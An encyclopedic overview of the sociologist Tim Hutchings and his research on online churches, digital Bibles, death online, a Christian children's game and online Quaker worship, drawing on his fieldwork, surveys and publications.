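# Tim Hutchings: scholar of digital religion at the University of Nottingham

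## Online churches: the Durham doctorate and the book that followed

Tim Hutchings is a British sociologist of digital religion, a term for both religious practice through digital media and the academic study of it. His work mostly concerns Christianity. He completed his doctorate at Durham University in 2010 with a study of five online churches. He then held research posts in Britain and Sweden, where he began studying digital Bibles and death online. Since 2018 he has taught religious ethics at the University of Nottingham, where he is an associate professor.

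In his doctoral thesis, *Creating Church Online*, Hutchings (2010) used "online church" for internet-based Christian communities that worship, talk, teach, make friends and support one another through computers. He declined to define "church" or "community" any further. If a group called itself a church, he studied it as one. He left theologians to decide whether it deserved the title, a question Christians argued about a good deal in the 2000s.

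### The dispute over online churches

The earliest online church on record opened in 1985, and its founders promised worship free from the distraction of other people's bodies. Online churches stayed small for almost twenty years. Charles Henderson, a Presbyterian minister in New Jersey, launched the First Church of Cyberspace in 1994, with forums and a daily chatroom service. Alpha Church, which a Methodist minister founded in 1998, invited visitors to take communion by eating and drinking at their screens.

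In 1998 the Barna Group, an American polling firm, forecast that by 2010 between 10 and 20 per cent of the population would rely mainly or wholly on the internet for religion. Hutchings points out that the forecast was based on what teenagers said they expected to do. Sixteen per cent of them thought they would replace church with the internet within five years, but only 4 per cent had ever gone online for a religious experience. Surveys by the Pew Internet and American Life Project found that people used the internet to supplement their local church. But Pew's questions covered religious emails, greetings cards and news stories, so online congregations might still have been different. They might have asked for the exclusive loyalty that churches traditionally expect, and nobody had good evidence either way.

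Many church authorities and theologians doubted that a community without physical presence could be a church. The Vatican ruled in 2002 that cyberspace could not substitute for the sacraments or for in-person community. The Church of England took a milder view in a 1999 report, which described online relationships as real but incomplete. Scholars of ritual also had doubts. Lorne Dawson thought the internet was too detached and glib a medium for religious experience, and Stephen O'Leary thought that a person at a screen remained a spectator, cut off from the ritual by "the box on the desk".

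Hutchings also disagreed with Christopher Helland about authority. Helland had distinguished "religion online", in which institutions broadcast to their followers, from "online religion", in which people interact freely, and he believed the internet suited only the second. Hutchings thought this overstated, since by the late 2000s dioceses and megachurches were sponsoring their own online communities. He also noticed that Dawson and O'Leary had done their research before 2004, when online churches first drew large crowds.

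### Five churches and three years of fieldwork

Hutchings chose churches that differed in medium, tradition and government.

| Church | Medium | Tradition | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church of Fools (2004) | 3D virtual building with avatars | Non-denominational, with Methodist funding | Managers from the satirical website Ship of Fools, and volunteer wardens |
| i-church (2004) | Forums and a text chatroom | Church of England, Diocese of Oxford | Paid web pastor, trustees and an advisory council |
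| St Pixels (2006) | Forums, blogs and a chatroom with sound and images | Non-denominational successor to Church of Fools | Management team, volunteer hosts and a large pool of lay worship leaders |
| Anglican Cathedral of Second Life (2007) | Building in the virtual world Second Life | Anglican, with no official link at its launch | Lay founder, later a priest, and volunteers |
| Church Online (2006) | Streamed video with a chatroom | American evangelical megachurch, LifeChurch.tv | Staff web pastor, with sermons from the senior pastor |

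The count of five churches treats Church of Fools and St Pixels as separate, though they were one community at two stages. Hutchings split them only when he found he had too much material for a single chapter. He never saw the 3D Church of Fools in use, because it closed after four months and had become a text website by the time he joined in 2005. His chapter on it therefore depends on members' memories, press reports and its leaders' writings.

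For the rest he relied on ethnography, in which a researcher takes part in a group's life over time, observing and interviewing its members. Over three years of fieldwork, Hutchings posted in forums, prayed in chatrooms, went to members' gatherings and interviewed over 100 people. He adapted each interview to its setting. Most St Pixels members spoke to him by telephone. At the Cathedral he typed his questions inside Second Life, because insisting on a phone call would have removed the disguise provided by people's avatars (their on-screen figures) and would have implied that he distrusted their medium. He also sent each draft chapter to at least four members of the group and discussed their objections in the text.

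Heidi Campbell, who published a study of Christian email lists in 2005, had stayed in members' homes to check what they told her, but Hutchings chose to trust his interviewees. He reports that those he later met were largely as they had described themselves. This is some reassurance, though people who attend gatherings probably have the least to hide. A broader limit is that Hutchings, an English churchgoer in his twenties, fitted in among the mostly older, well-educated and enthusiastic Christians he studied. He says that groups further from his own experience would have required a different approach.

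### Worship and friendship

At Church of Fools, the congregation typed the Lord's Prayer simultaneously, each person in a favourite version or language, and the lines scrolled up the screen together. Visitors could make their avatars kneel, cross themselves or raise their arms. An American Anglican who had expected to find the idea silly was annoyed that hers couldn't genuflect. One warden told Hutchings that her own legs began to ache when she stood her avatar up to preach, and stopped aching only when she found it a seat.

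In February 2009, 43 members of St Pixels gathered at a retreat centre at Morley in Derbyshire and, in the evening, logged on from 13 laptops to join 21 others around the world for a service. They chatted and walked about during the service, and several sang along to the hymns. The congregation was flippant for much of the evening, but when the prayers began the off-topic talk stopped, on screen and in the room, and people without computers called out names for others to type. This seems to count against Dawson's doubt that a flippant medium could carry religious feeling. Hutchings later asked for a transcript of a service. The managers agreed only if a team member first deleted every individual prayer, although these were almost all bare names and he had already seen them.

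Members also formed friendships that continued offline. They exchanged Christmas presents by post and visited one another across the Atlantic, and one American married an Englishman from the community. Some members took on burdens for the church, which is hard to reconcile with the fear that online Christianity would carry no obligations. Church of Fools attracted crowds of "trolls", visitors who came to disrupt it, and its wardens had little more than a clumsy "smite" button to eject them. One American mother stood guard at the virtual door for three hours, removing intruders until they gave up for the night.

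The evidence on Barna's question, whether online churches draw people away from local ones, is uneven. Church of Fools announced that 39 per cent of its visitors were not regular churchgoers. But one of its leaders told Hutchings that the survey was closer to a poll, which anyone could fill in twice, and that one answer consisted of 300 lines of pornography drawn in text characters. St Pixels had better figures. In its 2008 survey of 113 members, about 78 per cent went to a church at least monthly, so most were using the online church in addition to a local one. Hutchings also read all 262 entries posted on its members' blogs over 30 days. Fifty-one discussed involvement in a local church, and only 16 of those were complaints.

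### i-church

i-church shows how these themes pulled on one another, and it is also the case in which Hutchings was most entangled. The idea came from Richard Thomas, communications director of the Diocese of Oxford, who imagined a small, quasi-monastic community following a rule of prayer, study and social action in the spirit of St Benedict. The diocese expected about 30 members. It received some 700 applications. The first web pastor, Alyson Leslie, took up the post in 2004 and resigned within months, citing a lack of resources, members' expectations of individual pastoral care and confusion over who was in charge. i-church then closed its doors to newcomers until it had steadied itself. Church of Fools, which asked no commitment of anyone, had been able to let its crowds in.

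A second pastor, Russell Dewhurst, took over in 2005. The next year he surveyed all 250 registered members, and 114 replied. Half the respondents attended a local church and 35 per cent attended none. A quarter called i-church their main church, half called it one of several, and 24 per cent considered it just an interesting website. A fifth reported a mobility problem. For some of these people, the chatroom was the only way to worship with others. One woman with ME, a chronic illness that kept her from church, wrote to a fellow member about the evening when online prayer turned her messy lounge into a sanctuary.

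What people called i-church was a poor guide to how committed they were. One man who thought of it as a website attended its services, posted daily and kept a private record of its life for a year. Others would not call it a church because no online group could celebrate communion, but they were as active as anyone. Only 13 per cent of respondents frequently worshipped in the chatroom, and congregations were tiny, sometimes three people. Hutchings concluded that prayer and friendship mattered more to the community than its services did.

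Dewhurst announced his resignation in May 2007, and for most of a year i-church had no pastor. The elected council, until then an advisory body, had to govern by discussion and vote. At the end of 2007 the leader of a private spiritual direction group barred a member from contacting others in the group, and said the seal of the confessional covered his reasons. The argument grew to include every other grievance in the church, legal threats followed, and the trustees shut the website. i-church recovered under a third pastor, Pam Smith, whom the trustees appointed in 2008. She suspended the timetable of services, which had grown to four or five a day, and restarted with one a week.

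Hutchings argued that the pastor had been a symbol of unity as well as the final authority. Members disagreed about nearly everything but deferred to the office, and once it was vacant each faction had a reason to fight because it might win. This counts against Helland's view that hierarchy does not belong on the internet. In the survey, three-quarters of respondents had called the web pastor very or fairly important, and only 6 per cent wanted to rely entirely on volunteers (though only 14 per cent gave any money). But this was one crisis in one church, and Hutchings lists other causes, among them the private forums that had encouraged cliques. He was also the council's deputy chair at the time, and some trustees doubted that he could write about it impartially, all of which he discloses. The trustees he interviewed in 2009 gave much the same diagnosis, but they had restored the pastor's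 job themselves and had good reason to think it necessary.

From the five cases Hutchings drew a general account of how digital and everyday life connect. Online churches copy everyday life by using pews and liturgies, and become part of it when, for example, a member reads the forum over breakfast. They also stay separate from it through pseudonyms and private rooms, and do some things that are possible only online. All four happen at once, in proportions that vary with the person and the group. One member invites online friends to her house while another hides where she lives, and neither is using the church wrongly. The account is looser than a theory because it doesn't predict these proportions for a given church. But it shows what was wrong with the debate over substitution, which treated going online as a departure from ordinary life.

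### Why online churches look like churches

Copying is the most conspicuous of the four. Most groups built something with pews, although an online church could meet anywhere, even inside a cloud. In *The Politics of Familiarity*, Hutchings (2010) examined why, using the Cathedral of Second Life and Church Online. The American pastor and theologian Douglas Estes had attributed the copying to a cautious trial phase that would soon pass. Hutchings replied that it had lasted too long for that and must be useful. His reply has some force because researchers had described the same habit in 1998, but the large online churches were at most six years old in 2010.

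He distinguished visual, liturgical and organisational familiarity. The Cathedral had all three. Mark Brown, the Anglican layman who founded it, gave it a cruciform plan, flying buttresses and a brass eagle lectern, led services based on Evening Prayer, and later persuaded his bishop to ordain him. Church Online's website displayed no Christian symbols, but its services kept the hour-long format, worship bands and informal young pastors familiar from LifeChurch.tv's physical sites. LifeChurch.tv also built an exact replica of one of its Oklahoma buildings in Second Life, including the cartoon wallpaper in the corridors for children's groups, although it had no children's groups there.

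Hutchings found four purposes behind this use of familiar forms. The first is framing, which earlier scholars had noticed. A recognisable setting helps visitors understand where they are and how to behave. Several people found the Cathedral because they had searched Second Life for something Anglican. Familiar forms also make a church seem authentic. One woman joined i-church only because she knew that its leaders belonged to a recognised denomination, and a worshipper at the Cathedral said that its look and liturgy made the service feel real. i-church is a useful test of the argument because it copied the structures of existing churches but not their appearance. Dewhurst refused to use a candle as its logo, arguing that i-church should not pretend to do things it didn't do.

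The third purpose, supporting change, covers two claims. The first is that well-known liturgies let untrained people lead. St Pixels supports this, with more than 35 worship leaders, while Church Online's polished videos needed professional staff and left lay people little part in making them. The second claim came from the Cathedral's leaders, who believed that ancient-looking architecture would attract outsiders with a postmodern taste for tradition. Hutchings' evidence goes against this. He met an "eclectic witch" from Scotland who visited daily for the spiritual energy of the place, but she refused to attend services. A woman who had given up on local churches complained that the online ones reproduced all their pettiness. Regular churchgoers dominated both congregations, and Hutchings suggests that a ministry hoping to reach anyone else may have to stop those churchgoers from shaping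 it in their own image.

Brown supplied the fourth purpose, which Hutchings calls grounding. Praying with scattered strangers while alone at a desk is strange, and solid stone walls, even imaginary ones, make it less so. Brown called this a "perception trick". Grounding is a reply to Dawson and O'Leary, who had argued that people online can never forget that the setting is artificial. Hutchings argues that physical churches are artificial too, but worshippers have stopped noticing. He adds that humour also helps make online prayer feel less strange. A cartoon figure kneeling in prayer is faintly absurd, and joking about it keeps the absurdity from spoiling the prayer. This explanation works well for Church of Fools, whose hymn board showed impossibly high numbers, but less well for Church Online, where jokes in the chatroom were rather unwelcome. Many people there already listened to sermons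 by podcast and saw nothing odd in watching another. Hutchings concedes that familiarity may serve no special purpose for them and may simply be what they like.

Church Online also changed during the study in a way that partly supports Estes. Its first version, the Internet Campus, imitated a building so literally that it had a "Lobby" where people could chat only just before and after the service. In 2009 LifeChurch.tv renamed it, moved it closer to the IT department and added an open chatroom beside the video. The sermon and the format did not change. Some of the copying was therefore a trial phase, at least in the church with the most money to experiment.

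### The 2017 book

Hutchings limited the role of theory in his thesis, which he described as groundwork for larger theoretical studies. Seven years later he attempted one in *Creating Church Online: Ritual, Community and New Media* (Hutchings, 2017), which kept the thesis's main title but had a new subtitle. Like the thesis, the book combines ethnography with a history of online churchgoing from the 1980s, which it extends to the date of publication. By then, he writes, hundreds of thousands of people were involved with online congregations.

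Its main addition is a model of religious design under mediatization, the theory that institutions such as churches change as they come to depend on media and the ways media work. LifeChurch.tv's decision to move its online ministry towards the IT department is the kind of change the theory predicts. i-church is harder to explain, because a diocese tried to make the medium work like a parish and, after one collapse, more or less succeeded. The word "design" fits both cases because religious groups can shape their media settings as well as be reshaped by media.

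Hutchings connects the model with three further ideas, including digital networks and the third space. Digital networks are the personal ties that people maintain through media, often across several groups at once, instead of belonging to a single bounded community. The i-church members who counted it as one of their several churches are an example. Scholars of digital religion use the term "third space" for a setting between the official institution and private life, where people can try out forms of religion that neither would easily allow. In Church of Fools, three Dutch atheists regularly sat in one corner to argue about belief, and they logged out before services to free their places for worshippers.

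Existential vulnerability is exposure to illness, loneliness, loss and death, and its "terrains" are the places, now partly digital, where people face them. The thesis already contained an example in the oldest member of St Pixels, who logged on each night to say goodnight when the recorded church bell rang, typing that it tolled for him. He also posted hymn verses on his blog. After he died in 2008, the community named the bell after him, and another member took over posting the hymns, one verse a day.

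## Research posts in Britain and Sweden: digital Bibles and death online

Between his doctorate and his move to Nottingham, Hutchings held research posts at four universities, two of them in Sweden. He began with a 15-month fellowship at HUMlab, a digital humanities laboratory at Umeå University. He then became a research fellow at the Open University. According to a biography from the Religious Studies Project, a podcast site, he worked there on the future of the Bible as a digital text.

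By 2015 Hutchings was a postdoctoral researcher at Stockholm University in Existential Terrains, a programme that studied memory and meaning in digital culture. The media scholar Amanda Lagerkvist headed it from 2014 to 2018, according to Uppsala University. Two Wallenberg foundations and Stockholm University funded it.

He also returned to Durham as Research Fellow in Digital Discipleship. This was probably the last of the four posts, since his 2019 chapter *Digital Christianity* still gives a Durham address. Durham's centre for the subject was CODEC, which studies theology and digital culture and grew out of a small group at St John's College in about 2009. According to *Defining Digital Theology* (Phillips, Schiefelbein-Guerrero and Kurlberg, 2019), a charitable trust invited CODEC in 2014 to bid for an online portal of discipleship resources, which help people live as Christians. CODEC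 worked with more than 600 providers, but too few people visited the portal, and CODEC closed the project after 2017.

Some of Hutchings's work from these years continued his thesis. *The Virtual Construction of the Sacred* (2014), written with Stefan Gelfgren of Umeå University, examines representation and fantasy in the architecture of Second Life churches, and returns to the question of why online churches look like churches. He also studied pilgrimage and conversion testimonies, but his main new subjects were digital Bibles and death online.

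### Who reads a digital Bible?

A digital Bible is made to be read or heard on a phone, tablet or computer, and often has reminders, notes and sharing tools. Early in 2013, while at the Open University, Hutchings opened an online survey of digital Bible users, the first part of a project called CyberBibles. The anonymous survey took about ten minutes and was open to anyone who had ever read or heard the Bible on a digital device. Details were on the website of BigBible, a CODEC project that encouraged digital engagement with the Bible. Someone also shared the invitation on a forum for users of the Bible software Logos.

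In *E-Reading and the Christian Bible*, Hutchings (2015) analysed who the respondents were, how and why they read, and what the experience was like. He compared their answers with arguments among Christian commentators and with research on e-reading in other settings, including education. He found some distinctive and unexpected features of religious e-reading, and offered his conclusions about how digital media affect sacred text as initial hypotheses.

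That caution suits the sample, because people chose whether to take part and at least some heard of the survey in places where enthusiasts gather. Such a survey is a good way to learn what committed users do and the reasons they give, but it can't show how common any of this is among Christians. It will also tend to miss people who tried an app and went back to paper, and there may be many of them. When CODEC later surveyed young adults for Durham University's *Digital Millennials and the Bible*, more of the Bible users preferred a printed copy than a digital one.

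### How an app trains its readers

A survey of users also can't easily separate the habits people bring to an app from those they develop by using it. In *Design and the digital Bible*, Hutchings (2017) instead analysed the design of two products created by evangelical Christian companies, YouVersion and GloBible. YouVersion came from LifeChurch.tv, which also ran Church Online.

He took the concept of persuasive technology, meaning technology designed to change what its users do or believe, from the American social scientist B. J. Fogg. He also used procedural rhetoric, a term from the study of videogames for persuasion through rules and processes. For example, the designer of a farming game can make a case about debt by making debt hard to escape, without writing a word about it.

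YouVersion illustrates both. Swiatek's *YouVersion* describes an app with structured reading plans, a record of the user's progress, rewards for meeting goals, and "nudges", or notifications that bring people back. The reminders and rewards are clear examples of persuasive technology. The daily routine they encourage also reflects a view of Bible reading as something each believer does personally, every day, with a target. A church whose members mostly hear scripture read aloud at services would have little reason to build a progress tracker.

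Hutchings argued that both products train users in traditional evangelical ideas about reading. On this view, the material form of a sacred text, as well as its words, helps bring people up in a religion. In *Liquid Scripture*, a book on digital Bibles, the theologian Jeffrey Siker likewise concluded that YouVersion promotes evangelical ways of thinking about scripture.

It is less clear how deliberate this was. Christianity Today summarises Hutchings as saying that the developers applied Fogg's idea effectively but unintentionally, whereas he described his own subject as the products' "design intentions". Both descriptions could be true if the developers meant to encourage daily reading and arrived at Fogg's methods without trying to apply his theory.

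The design may also change the tradition it passes on. Swiatek reports that YouVersion's founder, Bobby Gruenewald, and his team found that people spent more time with the text when the more popular parts of the Bible came first. Hutchings raised a related worry in a lecture at Newbold College, a Seventh-day Adventist institution in England. According to Adventist World, he quoted the biblical scholar Bryan Bibb, who thinks electronic Bibles reshape the "effective canon", the parts of scripture that a community reads. A website that ranked verses by online popularity suggested that people mostly looked up those offering hope and encouragement, and that the technical passages were falling out of use. An evangelical company that wants people both to read the whole Bible and to keep opening the app could find that these aims conflict.

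The 2017 article also discussed whether digital media could reshape relationships of power in evangelical communities. Reading plans could have this effect, since whoever writes a popular plan decides what many people read each day, a choice that pastors might once have considered theirs.

Studying an app's design shows what it encourages, but users can ignore its notifications. *The People of the Screen* (Dyer, 2019), a later Durham thesis, examined what users do. Dyer ran focus groups with staff at three Bible software companies, including YouVersion, and with readers in three evangelical churches in the southern United States. The readers had a fairly sophisticated sense of which medium suited which purpose and social setting, but they often just used the nearest Bible, commonly a phone. Smartphones increased daily reading but lowered comprehension compared with print.

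Dyer also asked people to read the short book of Jude on paper or on a screen. Christianity Today reports that those using screens were nearly twice as likely to say they felt confused. He then gave participants a ten-day plan for the Gospel of John, and the digital readers used YouVersion and its daily reminders.

These results support Hutchings on habit, since people with the app read more often. They also limit his argument, because Dyer's readers were evangelicals who already valued daily reading, and the app helped them do what they wanted to do. An analysis of the app's design can't establish whether it would teach the same habit to a Catholic or a casual browser. And because the digital readers had both a screen and a reminder, it is hard to say which made the difference.

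### Religion as material culture

A Bible app can be studied as a religious object, like relics, vestments and church furniture, if the form of a Bible shapes its reader. Hutchings took up the wider study of religious objects with Joanne McKenzie, then a doctoral researcher at Durham working on social class and English evangelicalism. They edited *Materiality and the Study of Religion* (2016), whose thirteen chapters contribute to and evaluate the "material turn", a growing interest among scholars in religion's physical objects. Their introduction takes its title from the body of St Cuthbert, the Anglo-Saxon saint whose shrine is in Durham Cathedral. Hutchings' chapter, "Augmented graves and virtual Bibles", combined his two main subjects of the period, death online and digital Bibles.

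### Grief in the Church of Sweden

In 2012 and 2013, before he joined the Stockholm programme, Hutchings published chapters on dying and grieving online. In a talk for the programme's team, *The Existential Terrains of Digital Culture*, he described QR codes in graveyards, online pet cemeteries, virtual funerals, blogs by people who were dying, and bereaved people who kept writing to the dead on social media. He wanted to know who grieves online and why, and what talking to the dead might reveal about ritual and belief. The programme studied such cases alongside philosophies of technology, on the theory that what people do around a death shows what they value in digital life generally. In *Tourists at Chernobyl* (2018), Hutchings and Katya Linden applied the same interest in existential meaning to visitors at the site of the 1986 nuclear disaster.

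His main case study was the Church of Sweden, the national church, which has a large but declining membership and uses digital media heavily. *We are a United Humanity* (Hutchings, 2017) analysed two of its attempts to respond to grief: an installation in Swedish cemeteries that combined physical and digital technology, and a series of Facebook posts about death and sadness. In both, the church presented emotion as an experience all humans share, and used this to address religious and non-religious people together.

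This would understandably appeal to such a church. When the Church of Sweden released a one-minute, 360-degree film of a cemetery for people who could not visit one or found visiting too painful, it said that about half of Swedes light candles at a grave over the All Saints' weekend. Many of these people presumably do not share the church's beliefs, so a post about how everyone grieves can reach them when a post about the resurrection might not.

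Hutchings' evidence concerns the church's message, so it cannot show that audiences felt united. The message could also work against the church, because if grief unites everyone regardless of belief, a reader may reasonably wonder what the church adds. In a 2019 chapter, "Emotion, Ritual and Rules of Feeling", Hutchings urged other scholars of digital religion to pay more attention to emotion, starting with its place in the study of ritual.

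### Do angels make mourning religious?

In his Swedish posts, Hutchings deliberately blurred the line between religious and non-religious mourners. In a short 2019 article on angels and the digital afterlife, he argued that scholars drew that line too confidently. The article reviews other people's research and was written for specialists in nonreligion, very few of whom had studied death online.

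Researchers had found that bereaved people often write to the dead on social media. In most of these messages, the dead live in a parallel world with music and parties, close enough to hear the living, who will eventually join them. Angels also appear often. In *Angels not souls*, Walter (2011) examined online tributes to Jade Goody, a young British celebrity who died of cervical cancer in 2009. A few tributes mentioned souls, but many more mentioned angels. In some, angels carried Goody to heaven, as in Christian tradition. In others, she became an angel herself and continued to look after her two young children.

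Scholars disagreed about what it meant to write to the dead online. Jed Brubaker and Janet Vertesi, who studied MySpace profiles, took talk of reunion in heaven as an expression of Christian belief. The theologian Erinn Staley thought writing to a dead friend on Facebook was not religious, because nobody who does it expects a reply. Elizabeth Drescher thought religion was changing. After a former student of hers died, the student's Christian friends kept writing on the student's Facebook wall, and Drescher saw in this a new "shared theology" that lowered the barrier between the living and the dead.

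Tony Walter also believed that something new was happening, and suggested that it arose from a likeness between angels and the dead online. The dead online are always within reach, and an old photograph or a notification can bring them back without warning. Angels are similarly present and active, and carry messages through an unseen realm. Walter thought mourners might "like rather than believe" the idea of angels, using it when they needed it without holding a worked-out doctrine. He still classed this as "vernacular religion" because he thought that for many people religion is a way of coping.

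Hutchings disagreed with the label. His counterexample was William Sims Bainbridge, an atheist who had recreated dead relatives as avatars and used religious language to describe them, calling them "virtual resurrections". Hutchings also drew on Abby Day's interviews with non-religious people, some of whom sensed the presence of ghosts or angels. Day refused to call these experiences religious when the people themselves would not, and she argued that telling such stories was a way of keeping up a relationship with the dead. Hutchings took the term "existential beliefs" from Lois Lee. It covers ideas about meaning and death, whether or not they involve a god.

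Walter and Hutchings agree that angel talk is occasional and helps people to cope, so their disagreement is partly about whether that is enough to call it religion. The choice of word affects what researchers count. Rebecca Haughey and Heidi Campbell had argued that online grief for celebrities was a kind of implicit religion, partly because Michael Jackson's fans used words such as "angel", "heaven" and "God". Jimmy Sanderson and Pauline Hope Cheong studied mourning for Jackson on Twitter and thought religious vocabulary gave fans a common language for affection and comfort. Counting words can't show which reading is right, so Hutchings asked for more interviews and long-term fieldwork, and for questions that avoid religious vocabulary, as Day's had.

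He also suggested borrowing from designers, who learn about people's attitudes by making things for them to react to. Elizabeth Buie, for instance, interviewed 24 people about transcendent experiences and then developed a game in which players invented gadgets to enhance such experiences. He wanted studies from more of the world, since most existing ones came from English-speaking countries, particularly in North America.

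The objection to word counts seems right, though Hutchings had no new interviews of his own to use instead. He would let mourners decide for themselves whether they are being religious, as he had with groups that called themselves churches. But someone who posts "heaven has gained an angel" may never have considered the question.

### The Journal of Religion, Media and Digital Culture

The *Journal of Religion, Media and Digital Culture* published its first issue in January 2012. According to Phillips and colleagues, Hutchings developed it with CODEC. He was its editor by the time he was at the Open University, and he kept the post through his moves to Stockholm, Durham and Nottingham.

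The International Society for Media, Religion and Culture (ISMRC), which has held international conferences every two years since 1996, endorsed the journal in 2017. Hutchings called 2017 a year of "big changes" in the title of an editorial. That December the Dutch academic publisher Brill (2017) announced that it had launched the journal under his editorship, with three issues a year in print and online, although it was already in its sixth volume. Members of the society's board sit on the editorial board, and the society says the journal also publishes special issues tied to its conferences.

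In its announcement, Brill invited work on any religious tradition, medium or region. The main focus was recent media, but historical studies were also eligible. Their inclusion fitted a complaint Hutchings had made to the Religious Studies Project, that his field had a "particularly troubled relationship to history" and struggled to tell what was really new.

He was still the editor in September 2021, according to Burns (2021) in *The Journal of Religion, Media and Digital Culture (RMDC)*. By 2023, the names on the journal's editorial were Lundmark and Reintoft Christensen.

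*Global Perspectives on Religion, Media and Public Scholarship* (Hutchings, Asamoah-Gyadu and colleagues, 2020) grew out of a panel that Hutchings chaired at the society's 2018 conference in Boulder, Colorado. It appeared in the 2020 special issue on public scholarship, meaning academic work addressed to people outside universities. Hutchings wrote the introduction and conclusion and asked three scholars from different regions how religious communities engage the public and how scholars should do so.

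In his introduction, Hutchings pointed out that researchers in this field describe people who already describe themselves. A scholar's account of a church competes with the church's own, and perhaps with what the church says about scholars. Journalists, film-makers and politicians have also treated many religious groups with hostility, which he thought increased a researcher's responsibility to represent those groups fairly. He doubted that the usual advice, to train journalists in religious literacy, would help as much as it once had, because journalism was itself under threat.

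The replies showed how much the task depends on place. Kwabena Asamoah-Gyadu, writing from Ghana, described African media as so full of religion that no scholar of society there could treat it as optional. Giulia Evolvi wrote about Catholic parts of Europe, where young Muslims, atheists and conservative Catholic campaigners all use the internet to speak as marginalised groups. She recommended working with the communities one studies but admitted that this is hard when one disagrees with them. Sam Han discussed state regulation in Asia and questioned the habit of judging public scholarship by European standards.

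## At Nottingham since 2018: religious ethics, school teaching and technology

Hutchings joined the University of Nottingham in 2018 and was still an assistant professor in 2019. His staff page now lists him as Associate Professor of Religious Ethics in the Department of Philosophy. He teaches two undergraduate courses, "Religion, Media and Ethics", which is close to his research, and "Abraham's Children", which introduces methods and theories for studying religion, with particular attention to religious pluralism and contact between faiths. He has also taught research methods, death studies, popular culture and digital media.

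At Nottingham he has continued to study digital Christianity and has also begun to study Religious Education (RE), the school subject in England and Wales that teaches about religious and non-religious beliefs.

### A Bible game for children

*Guardians of Ancora* is a mobile game for children aged 8 to 11. The England and Wales branch of Scripture Union, a Christian charity that dates from 1867, launched it in 2015. On the game's page, Scripture Union promises that it is free, with no in-app purchases, and hopes that millions of children will use it to "discover Jesus". In 2017 the charity announced a million plays, though that figure doesn't measure how many children played or for how long.

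Hutchings studied the game in *The Light of a Thousand Stories* (2019), an article for a journal issue on religion, media and community edited by Oliver Krüger and Andrea Rota. Vincent Gonzalez had catalogued 1,652 religious games by November 2018, about two-thirds of them Christian or biblical, but most researchers preferred to study how mainstream games portray religion. The few who wrote about Christian games concentrated on American ones, particularly those about war at the end of the world.

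Ian Bogost, who introduced the idea of procedural rhetoric, complained that Christian designers added Bible scenes to ordinary running-and-jumping games, so players learned nothing about faith from the rules. Rachel Wagner argued that games must offer choices, which is a theological difficulty for a designer who believes that God foreordained the crucifixion and so can hardly let a player prevent it.

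Hutchings interviewed the product developer, Maggie Barfield, by telephone in February 2018. She had originally been assigned to revamp Scripture Union's printed Bible materials for children, but found that children didn't want more print. She decided to make a game that any child would play because it was good, and that would move the child towards God. A major donor backed the project, whose budget had "a ridiculous number of noughts". Barfield worked with Dubit, a secular company that specialises in children's games, and took no inspiration from other Christian games, which she thought lacked risk, chance and balance.

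The game is set in Ancora, a hillside city with a shining tower, the Spire, which is powered by stories. The stories have disappeared, and the player recovers them by entering episodes from the life of Jesus. The episodes all work in much the same way, with the player using three controls to follow a line of dots across rooftops, up ladders and down ropes, while overhearing townspeople gossip about what Jesus has just done. Back in Ancora, the dots become "Firebugs" that brighten the Spire. Then the light fades and the player has to go out again. By November 2018 the game had 11 stories, including four healings but no parables.

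The game also asks children about their own faith. The first time a player opens it each day, a character called the Guildmaster asks a question, such as whether it is important to go to church. Scripture Union commissioned an analysis of players' activity, which identified four groups: "gamers", "socializers", "readers" and "meanderers". The game can then vary its prompts, so it might ask a child who spends a lot of time reading whether Jesus has ever surprised them, and encourage one who is always rushing around to do something quieter. This is close to the persuasive technology Hutchings had found in YouVersion, but more personal, because the prompts depend on how each child plays.

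He accepted part of Bogost's criticism. Guardians of Ancora borrows its running and jumping from other games, and the player often hears about biblical events instead of taking part in them. But Hutchings thought its central quest did make an argument through play. The player changes the world by learning the Bible, which is what evangelical churches promise their members. This is a persuasive reading of the Spire, although a child can light it by collecting dots without paying much attention to the story.

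Hutchings interviewed "Anna" to find out how churches used the game. She had helped run a four-day holiday club at a large evangelical Church of England parish. The club followed a Scripture Union package based on the game and attracted 25 to 30 children, aged 4 to 11. Each day they hunted for a lost treasure, learned a Bible story connected with it and watched a model Spire grow brighter. Volunteers had built the Spire from garden canes, with a dimmable bulb inside.

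The church's iPad had been stolen, so the children did not play the game at the club. Instead, the volunteers told them about it at the end of the week and sent them home to try it. Some families reported that on the way home their children had pretended a lamp post was the Spire, then gone indoors to read their Bibles quickly and make it shine.

For this church, the game was mainly a source of characters, costumes and publicity. The volunteers adapted the material freely, shortening the programme, dropping the drama sketches and turning a character called Antiqua into Fabulo, who was a great success. Hutchings' earlier research had dealt with people who worshipped through digital media, whereas this congregation organised a week of crafts, songs and exercise around a digital game it hardly used.

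Barfield said that at least 80 per cent of children in school clubs had no faith background, whereas all but two of the children at Anna's club came from churchgoing families. Both accounts could be accurate, since schools and churches draw on different groups, but Barfield was relaying club leaders' reports about her own product. She also believed that the game put adults and children on an equal footing. In her account, children played better than the adults and then felt able to ask hard questions, such as whether praying hard enough would bring a dead grandmother back to life. A club without the game could not test this. Hutchings had interviewed only two adults and no child players, and he asked for further research in families, schools and churches.

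### Online worship and digital theology

In 2021 Hutchings published a chapter on British Quakers who worshipped online. He had studied Woodbrooke, a Quaker study centre that had offered online worship for years. British Quakers mostly worship in silence until someone feels moved to speak. They contrast with the five churches of his doctorate because a silent meeting has no sermon, set liturgy or elaborate building to reproduce online.

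The pandemic made Woodbrooke's practice much more common, because restrictions prevented Quakers from meeting in person for most of 2020 and many local meetings moved online. Hutchings lists Christian responses to Covid-19 among his current studies, along with online worship, Christian videogames and religious journalism, but he gives no results on his staff page.

He returned to his first subject in "Online Christian Communities", a chapter written with the Brazilian communication scholar Moisés Sbardelotto for *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Theology* (2026). The publisher describes the handbook as the first comprehensive overview of theological reflection on digital technology, and says the pandemic is one reason the field has grown. In his thesis, Hutchings had left theologians to decide whether an online church was really a church. Kayko Driedger Hesslein addresses that kind of question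 in a separate chapter of the handbook. Hutchings and Sbardelotto's chapter is in the part on ministry.

Hutchings had already worked across disciplines on *Digital Humanities and Christianity* (2021), which he edited with Claire Clivaz, a New Testament scholar. Researchers in the digital humanities use computers to study texts and other sources, and use humanities methods to study digital culture. In their introduction, Hutchings and Clivaz trace Christian involvement back to 1949, when the Jesuit priest Roberto Busa created a computerised index to the works of Thomas Aquinas. In 1957 a minister, John W. Ellison, published a computer-compiled concordance to an English Bible. But the first scholarly monograph on the Bible in digital culture, Siker's *Liquid Scripture*, did not come out until 2017.

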